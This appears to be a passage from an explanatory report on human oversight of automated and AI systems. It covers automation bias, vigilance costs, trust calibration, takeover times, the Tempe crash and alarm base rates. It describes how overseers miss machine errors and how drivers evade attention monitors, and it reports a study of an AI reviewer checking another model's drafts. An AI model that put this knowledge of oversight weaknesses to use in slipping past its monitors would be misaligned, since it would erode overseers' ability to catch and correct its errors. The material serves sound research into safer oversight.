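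Giving a person the final decision increases her effort if she and the organisation want different projects. If the AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time and its choice gives her half the benefit of her preferred project, her effort is 0.6 when she decides and 0.2 when the AI does. But the AI in the basic model either finds the best project or makes no recommendation. An overseer has a harder problem when a machine's wrong answers look the same as its right ones.

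Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models someone who sees an AI system's signal about a job candidate and can find out the truth at a cost. If the cost is 10 per cent of the value of a correct decision, she checks whenever the signal leaves her less than 90 per cent sure. When a signal makes her 85 per cent sure, she checks and decides correctly, but when it makes her 95 per cent sure, she does not check and is wrong one time in twenty. More precise AI can therefore make the combined decision less accurate.

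To test this, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They decided whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international skills survey that had measured this ability. Recruiters worked either without AI or with a system that was right in about 75, 85 or nearly 100 per cent of cases, and the instructions stated how accurate the system was. The main analysis covers the last 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

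| Assistance | Followed the AI | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker system clearly spent more time, but they did not open significantly more sections of the applications. The evidence on accuracy is much less clear, because the difference of one percentage point between the 75 and 85 per cent systems could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker system did better on a ten-point score that also counted their confidence, but this result was at the edge of statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

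Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes instead that the company would have done better without the recruiters, because those with the better system were right 74 per cent of the time, whereas the system alone would have been right 85 per cent. Collins also notes that the instructions contained warmer praise for the better system and described it as having made "a few" mistakes instead of "some". This wording may have changed the recruiters' behaviour more than the accuracy figure did. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to.

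Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many of the machine's errors the recruiters caught. A rough calculation from the averages in the table suggests that they overruled more than nine in ten of the weaker system's errors but only about half of the better system's. They also overruled about 31 per cent of the weaker system's correct recommendations and about 22 per cent of the better system's. If overruling a correct recommendation did little harm, the weaker system might be safer to supervise. But the two systems made different mistakes, and the better system's may have been harder to spot.

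*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer in place of a person. The researchers told a language model how common defects were, then had it check another model's drafts. It checked more when the stated rate was higher, but 96 per cent of its reviews either looked up nothing or made all nine lookups needed to check every line. It switched from one to the other at a defect rate between 2 and 5 per cent. The folder example would predict this pattern, since a check there is either worth making or not. The result is not direct evidence about people, but a company that replaces its human overseer with an AI reviewer may meet the same problem.

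Paying for vigilance becomes harder as machines improve. If an employer offers a bonus for each bad action caught, the bonus has to exceed the cost of one check divided by the prevalence of bad actions. That threshold is 100 times the cost of a check when 1 per cent of actions are bad, and 1,000 times when 0.1 per cent are. Using a fuller model, Bastani and Cachon (2025, summarised in *Flow-by-Flow*, 2026) show that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that even a motivated supervisor can check only so many outputs.

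Overseers may also misjudge how good the machine is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such misperceptions affect people's effort. It cites a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors may never learn whether the machine is better than they are. An employee who has stopped opening folders because bad deletions seem rare will not find out if such deletions become common, unless someone later notices that a file is missing.

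## Reliance on a machine's advice

Suppose the file-storage agent adds a recommendation to every prompt, either "safe to delete" or "keep". The employee who approves deletions can open the folder, go by the recommendation, or combine the two. Reliance is the weight she gives the machine's output when she decides.

Automation bias is an error caused by a machine's advice, and it has two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by deleting payroll records because an AI agent labelled them safe to delete. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If the agent normally warns her about folders that hold the only copy of something but once fails to, she may assume that a backup exists. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal effects of the EU's explicit mention of the bias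 in the Act.

Automation bias concerns a wrong decision and its cause, whereas complacency concerns how often a person checks. An employee who never opens a folder to check the machine's recommendation may be complacent even in a year when every recommendation is right. One who opens the folder, sees payroll records that contradict the machine's label and still believes the label has made an error of commission without being complacent. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, divides the terms differently, linking wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The vigilance decrement can occur without advice from a machine, so a researcher can separate it from automation bias by giving a second group the same task without the aid.

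### When following the machine is correct

A person who makes a wrong decision by following wrong advice may still have judged well. Suppose the agent recommends 1,000 deletions and is right about 950 of them. If the employee follows every recommendation, she makes 50 mistakes. If she instead opens each folder and refuses whenever she disagrees, and her own checks are wrong 10 per cent of the time, she allows 5 of the 50 bad deletions and refuses 95 of the 950 harmless ones. That makes 100 mistakes, twice as many as she makes by following the agent. Yet an investigator who looked into any of the 50 bad deletions she accepted by following the agent would find that she had taken wrong advice without opening the folder.

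If all mistakes are equally harmful, she should overrule the agent only if her checks are wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. But if losing a needed folder is ten times as bad as keeping a useless one, following the agent is as bad as keeping 500 useless folders, and checking is as bad as keeping 145, so she should check. How much a person should trust a machine therefore depends on how reliable each of them is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. To demonstrate automation bias convincingly, researchers need a task in which people have a better source of information than the machine.

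### Flying with and without an aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had a computer that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned these students that the computer could be wrong but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

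Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA with matching error rates, gives more detail. The computer failed to announce six of 100 events and gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong instructions followed | 65% | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 94% | 82% |
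| Correct responses overall | 89% | 84% |

The first row is good evidence of omission errors because both groups faced the same six events. Errors of commission were even more common. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all six.

Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that students without the aid out-performed those with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but students with the aid did better over the whole task, as the last row shows. The aid added about eleven correct responses on ordinary events and removed about six on the twelve it got wrong. It was therefore useful if all events mattered equally, and harmful if a mistake on one of those twelve was more than about 1.8 times as bad as a mistake on an ordinary one.

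The students underrated the computer, putting its reliability at about 81 per cent when it was really 94 per cent. The more often they thought it gave wrong instructions, the fewer wrong instructions they followed (a correlation of −0.44). The feeling that the computer had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map was a stronger predictor, with a correlation of 0.66. One of Skitka's explanations is that people work less hard when they share a task, and that a computer can take the place of a team member. The correlations come from 39 people who answered a questionnaire after the flights, so they don't establish a cause.

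In a second experiment with 144 students, neither working in pairs nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction reduced either kind of error. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but the lesson had no significant effect on how many unannounced events they missed. The section on interfaces covers other remedies, such as explanations and forced reflection.

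### Experts and divided attention

Pilots made errors similar to those of the students, who may not have cared much about a simulated gauge. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely warned of an engine fire. The organisers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A designer relying on interviews with these pilots would have predicted the wrong behaviour. This trial had no comparison group, but in a separate study 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing.

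Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found automation bias and complacency in both experts and novices, and proposed attention as a shared explanation. Complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, an operator busy with a joystick may not notice that a gauge reading contradicts the computer's advice.

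Experiments on monitoring support this account. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, reports that people detected almost all of the automation's failures when monitoring was their only task, but fewer when they had other tasks as well and the automation was highly reliable. Researchers got the same results with highly experienced pilots and with rarer faults. Extra work meant to relieve an overseer's boredom may therefore draw attention away from the machine.

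Inattention can't explain every error of commission, since a person may look at the gauge and still believe the computer. Designers can make the gauge easier to see, but that helps only people who haven't looked at it.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite errors in using automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They called it "abuse" when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who have to work with the result, which can lead to both misuse and disuse. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much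 of the potential benefit.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not rely on it because he has no time to switch it on, or may rely on one he doubts because he doubts himself more. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. If an operator with calibrated trust expressed it as a probability, 95 per cent of the recommendations he considered 95 per cent likely to be right would be right.

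Trust needs more than calibration on average, and Lee and See add two requirements. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is whether that trust reflects particular functions and moments instead of the system as a whole. Suppose the agent's 95 per cent accuracy combines 99 per cent on 900 ordinary folders with 59 per cent on 100 unusual ones, while the employee's checks are still wrong 10 per cent of the time.

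| Policy | Mistakes on ordinary folders | Mistakes on unusual folders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the agent every time | 9 | 41 | 50 |
| Rely on her own checks every time | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Follow on ordinary folders, check unusual ones | 9 | 10 | 19 |

Someone who assumes the agent is 95 per cent reliable on every folder is right about its average but still makes more than twice as many mistakes as necessary. To use the third policy, she has to know which folders the agent finds difficult, which she can't learn from its overall accuracy.

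A general suspicion of machines may not help people detect their failures. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53 per cent of automation failures, while low scorers detected 19 per cent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

### Learning from rare failures

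A reliable machine makes too few mistakes for an overseer to calibrate her trust by keeping track of them. Suppose the machine is wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases and she checks 100 recommendations perfectly. There is a 61 per cent chance that she finds no errors, and the machine looks flawless. If she finds any, its error rate appears to be at least 1 per cent, twice the true rate.

Relying on the agent also reduces what she learns about it. At 20 recommendations a day, the agent makes about one error every ten working days. If she opens one folder in ten, she comes across an error about once every 100 working days.

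Lee and See describe a feedback loop between trust in automation and reliance on it. People tend to monitor automation less when they trust it, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. People who don't use a machine see little of what it can do, so their trust is unlikely to grow. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust may therefore end up relying on the machine very differently, with one leaving everything to it and the other working by hand.

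In Lee and Moray's process control experiments, a fault lowered operators' trust most strongly at first, and the effect then faded. An equation that modelled this fading effect accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. If trust recovers in this way and faults are rare, an operator's trust will partly depend on how long ago the last fault occurred, which is of little use in predicting the next one.

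### Rejecting good advice after a mistake

People who see a machine make a mistake may reject its advice even though it is still better than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for this in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

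Earlier work on automation found similar reactions. Lee and See report that people who expect a machine to be perfect may stop using it when they find that it isn't. Trust depends heavily on a machine's worst behaviour, and a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error. Self-confidence also discourages people from using automation. In one study, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

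Whether one mistake justifies giving up on a machine depends on when it happens. Suppose the employee thinks the agent is equally likely to be good, with an error rate of 1 per cent, or bad, with an error rate of 20 per cent. If its first recommendation is wrong, the probability that it is bad rises to 95 per cent. If the first error comes after 50 correct recommendations, that probability is about 0.05 per cent, and she should rely on the agent much as before. The exception is an error that suggests something has changed, such as one that follows a software update.

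Disuse can look like careful oversight, because an overseer who often overrules the machine appears to be checking its advice. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, for example, overruled many correct recommendations. A company that counts overrides as a sign of independent judgement would give them credit for those mistakes.

### Advice from AI systems

Wrong advice from AI can mislead even medical specialists. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a category on a standard scale of suspicion, which supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These are large effects, although choosing the wrong category is not the same as missing a cancer. Experience doesn't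 always protect people, however. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39). MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, reports that combinations are more promising for tasks that people do better than AI, and for creating content. Overseers mostly make decisions, and on decision tasks the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone.

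The deletion example can reproduce this pattern. The agent is right 95 per cent of the time and the employee's own checks are right 90 per cent of the time. If she cannot tell when to prefer which and follows each half the time, she is right 92.5 per cent of the time, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the agent. However, the comparison assumes that a company knows in advance which of the two is better. Average accuracy also gives little weight to rare, severe errors, which are often the reason for having an overseer.

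Another hope is that people will correct unfair advice. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, see this potential in recruiting, where AI systems may reinforce existing gender bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people do this in a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one programmed to be fair.

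The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that professionals were equally likely to follow advice from a fair system and an unfair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it, and the remaining bias presumably came from the professionals themselves. The Policy Lab concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

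An earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024), states that these professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. The two findings are compatible, because people can overrule a machine often without overruling it in the right cases. In the off-switch game, such an overseer resembles a switch that goes off at random. The evidence doesn't quite show that these professionals overruled the AI at random, since they may have corrected some individual unfair recommendations even though the rates for whole systems were similar.

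The experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's language models, whose advice is harder to check. The students in the flight simulator could check the computer against a gauge that was always right, but someone reading several paragraphs of fluent reasoning may have only their own knowledge to check it against. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, consulting a single AI adviser that might be defending the wrong answer did not make people more accurate. This test is harsher than everyday use, because assistants don't normally have instructions to defend a wrong answer.

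AI systems also outperform people at more tasks than they did in 2023, and in the meta-analysis, adding a person lowered performance on tasks where the AI outperformed people. If a system is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a person checking it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, overruling the system whenever they disagree doubles the number of mistakes. The person can improve on the system only if she knows which of its answers are less reliable than her own.

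## Taking over when the machine fails

When a machine breaks down or meets a situation it can't handle, someone has to do its work, and many designs give this job to the overseer. A takeover is the transfer of control from the machine to the person during operation. A design that depends on takeovers assumes that a person relieved of a task can resume it at short notice.

### Bainbridge's ironies

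Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation itself undermines this assumption. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants. By an irony she meant a result that is the direct opposite of what one would expect. Her argument about takeovers runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest.
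2. Operators keep their skills by using them. Without practice, their physical control gets worse and their knowledge of the process becomes harder to recall.
3. Operators know what the process is doing at any moment because they are controlling it.
4. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which usually calls for unusual actions.
5. The operator therefore needs more skill than average at a moment when automation has left him with less.

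An experienced operator who changes a setting makes few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that someone who has spent years monitoring a process may control it like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

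She knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, including the confidence it gives them that they could take over if necessary.

Bainbridge relies on reasoning and examples, with little measurement. She also mentions a concern that early automated plants ran well because their operators had once controlled them by hand. If so, a plant's early safety record is weak evidence of how the next generation of operators will cope.

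An operator who takes over from a failed machine may lack awareness of the current situation, practised skill, or time to respond, and a remedy for one of these may not help with the others. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. If a failure leaves five minutes to respond, even an operator who practised yesterday has to act without that understanding.

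### Routine gains and failure costs

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested part of this argument by combining 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given step, or if it also covered later steps, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, to measure how consistently people's results rose or fell with the degree of automation.

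| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus tended to improve routine work and worsen performance after a failure. The correlations show the direction of each effect but not its size, so a designer can't use them to calculate whether the routine gains outweigh the losses.

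The pattern was strongest in the six experiments where the more automated system selected actions and the less automated one only supplied information. In these experiments, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advise keeping people involved in choosing actions if takeovers are a serious concern. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 correlation is weak support for a general rule.

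Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce from experimental data. Most of the 18 experiments used students, although the results of the three with expert participants did not clearly differ from the rest.

### How long drivers take

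Partial automation controls a car while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. Conditional automation lets the driver do something else, such as watch a video, until the car issues a takeover request. The driver then has to look up, understand the traffic, choose a response, and get hands and feet back to the controls. The time budget is the time from the request until the automation reaches its limit.

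*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles.

Drivers who take a long time to take over may have been able to act sooner. In the study with the longest average, the request came with a 60-second countdown, so drivers had no reason to hurry. An earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. If a designer changes the time budget after measuring takeover time, the takeover time will therefore probably change too.

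Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were faster in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. Because an earlier takeover makes drivers faster, experiments that repeat the event may underestimate how long drivers take on the road, where they may go months before their first takeover.

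Average times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In one experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers in dense traffic took over in 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. Takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. If these followed a log-normal distribution, a common model for such data, a system that allowed five seconds would give about 11 per cent of drivers too little time.

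Speed is also a poor measure of takeover quality. Liang and colleagues treat a takeover as starting with the driver's first conscious input, typically turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent. A driver can do either before understanding the situation. With short time budgets, drivers take over quickly but less well, and tend to overreact. Longer budgets give steadier control and fewer accidents, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the benefit levels off and drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm.

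Earlier reviews considered less than seven seconds too little time for a fully distracted driver to take over, and ten seconds adequate. Liang and colleagues prefer to adapt the time allowed, adding a buffer to the takeover time predicted for the driver and situation. This would help slow drivers, but the car would need to predict both the driver's response and its own limit early enough. Most of the evidence comes from simulators. Records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers give a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds, so figures from one setting can't safely be applied to the other.

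### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

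| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
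| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The company had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the system relied on the operator to take control but gave her no alert. When the second ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, so it was still not allowed to brake hard. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less than a third of the shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection and too late to help even a very fast driver.

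The design therefore depended on the operator noticing the danger unaided. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

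The operator had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The training included dummies that imitated pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. The crash is therefore evidence about how operators lose awareness and time to react, rather than how they lose skill.

Her employer banned phones and had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

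Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver to record unusual events. The company then moved this task to a tablet and left one operator in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. The change removed a second person who could watch the road and gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from it.

Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking in autonomous mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but they suggest that a working automatic safeguard could have compensated for the operator's inattention.

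The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and the company's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Watching a television show is a more deliberate breach than a lapse of attention, but the 18 earlier cases gave the company reason to expect such behaviour.

### Watching the driver

After the crash, the company returned to two operators per car and installed cameras that detect when the driver has looked away for several seconds. The system alerts the driver at once and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem. The company also changed the driving software and limited its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this case does not test whether monitoring works.

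In the Tempe crash, the operator needed to brake fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. An alert after three seconds of looking down would have come three seconds before impact, leaving her one second to understand the scene and brake. That would probably have been too late for a full stop, though earlier braking could have reduced the speed. But seven of her glances down in the final three minutes had lasted at least three seconds, so repeated alerts and a call from a supervisor might have ended the habit before the car reached the pedestrian.

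Drivers may also learn to get around the monitor instead of watching the road. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published a month-long study of 14 people driving with Tesla's Autopilot. The drivers learned to respond to its attention reminders by nudging the steering wheel, and carried on with other activities. A camera that tracks the eyes is harder to get around, but it can't detect whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about it. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road under partial automation, but that the wider literature is mixed.

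Regulators have nevertheless adopted monitoring. The EU's General Safety Regulation requires a distraction warning in new types of car from July 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026. In the United States, the NTSB can only make recommendations. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, it asked six manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged, and after Tempe it asked the federal road safety regulator to check that companies testing automated cars monitor their operators adequately.

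### Evidence of lost skill

Monitoring can't preserve an overseer's ability to do a task, even if it keeps her attention on it. The best-known recent evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

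The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and it had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The patients in the two periods were different, and other changes at the centres could have affected the results. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less thoroughly because they were used to the system pointing out growths. Practice without the system might correct either problem, but even a doctor who practises regularly could search less thoroughly as soon as the system is switched off.

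The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, extends Bainbridge's argument to people who oversee AI. It suggests that a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years may lose the sense for strategic omissions that she developed by drafting contracts herself. This is plausible, but the article offers no measurements of lost skill. Reviewing is also practice, though probably a weaker kind, and a lawyer who compares several drafts a day may learn things she would not have learned from writing one.

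### Practice, simulators and safe states

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This maintains both skill and awareness, but it adds mistakes when the operator is less accurate than the machine. If the file-storage agent sorts folders with a 1 per cent error rate and an employee's is 5 per cent, having her sort 100 folders in every 1,000 raises the expected number of mistakes from 10 to 14. The company should accept the four extra mistakes only if her practice prevents greater losses when the agent fails. In medicine, the patients seen during practice would suffer from the extra mistakes, though the machine could check the doctor's work before she finishes.

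Simulators avoid this drawback and can present rare emergencies. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because they rarely need a person to intervene. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes the criticism further and suggests that training, procedures and design can themselves worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

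Neither kind of practice gives the operator more time. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge concluded that the response must be automatic, and that nobody should build the process if a reliable response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut down automatically. An aircraft has to keep flying, but a file-storage agent can stop deleting files and wait until someone understands the problem.

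Cars fall between these cases because they can stop, but not safely everywhere. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts to stop itself. A driver's failure to respond is then less dangerous, because the design no longer relies on her as the last safeguard.

This remedy works only if the machine detects that it needs help. The car in Tempe reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and it didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". If a machine misinterprets a situation and shows no outward sign of trouble, nothing prompts the overseer to act or triggers the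 machine's own emergency routine.

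## Compliance with alarms, procedures and approval prompts

Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but this helps only if the overseer complies, for example by investigating an alarm or reading an approval prompt before answering it. An overseer who lets a bad action through despite a warning may have missed the warning, misjudged it, or knowingly disregarded it, and each failure needs a different remedy.

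Suppose the file-storage agent adds the line "No backup exists" to its approval prompt for the payroll folder, and the employee still presses "Allow". A larger warning might help if she clicked without reading the line, and a list of the folder's contents might help if she read it but assumed that the accountant keeps copies. Neither would help if she knew that company procedure required her to phone the accountant but skipped the call because the last three had been a waste of time. In that case, a quicker way to reach the accountant might help.

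The agent's log records the same click in each case. The click looks like compliance because the prompt required an answer and the user gave one.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Overseers often have good reason to doubt an alarm. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is bad, and an alarm goes off for 95 per cent of bad actions and 5 per cent of good ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
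|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good actions | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, which is less than 2 per cent. The general formula is Bayes' rule. If π is the prevalence of bad actions, s the share of them that trigger the alarm, and q the share of good actions that trigger it, then

P(bad, if alarm) = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

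*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies this formula to the screening of whole populations and calls the problem the "base-rate trap". Better detection barely helps, because even if the alarm caught every bad action, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the alarm would have to go off for fewer than 1 in 1,000 good actions, instead of 1 in 20.

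Checking every alarm may still be worthwhile. At five minutes each, 5,090 checks take about 424 hours and find 95 bad actions, or about one every four and a half hours. That time is well spent if a bad action destroys the payroll records, but not if it misplaces a draft. But a designer who sets the alarm to go off at the slightest suspicion, so that it misses very little, assumes that the overseer will spend those 424 hours checking.

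When nearly all alarms are real, the overseer should obey them. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives the example of a control room operator who must decide whether to start cleaning a milk container after an alert indicates that it is empty. If the operator also thinks it is empty, the probability that it is empty is 99.997 per cent. Inspecting an empty container costs 750 Israeli shekels, and cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. Obeying the alert therefore has an expected cost of about 0.15 shekels, compared with about 750 for an inspection. Obeying is the best choice even when the operator suspects that the alert is false, so his own judgement does not improve the decision.

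### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

In the table above, silence is more trustworthy than an alarm. Only 5 of the 94,910 actions without an alarm are bad, or about 1 in 19,000. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it doesn't. Reliance in this sense is narrower than the weight a person gives to any machine output. In these terms, the errors of commission in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator showed too much compliance, and the errors of omission showed too much reliance.

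*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the two responses as somewhat independent, since different factors affect them. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* measures them separately by comparing a person's criterion without an alarm system to their criterion when the system signals danger and when it signals safety.

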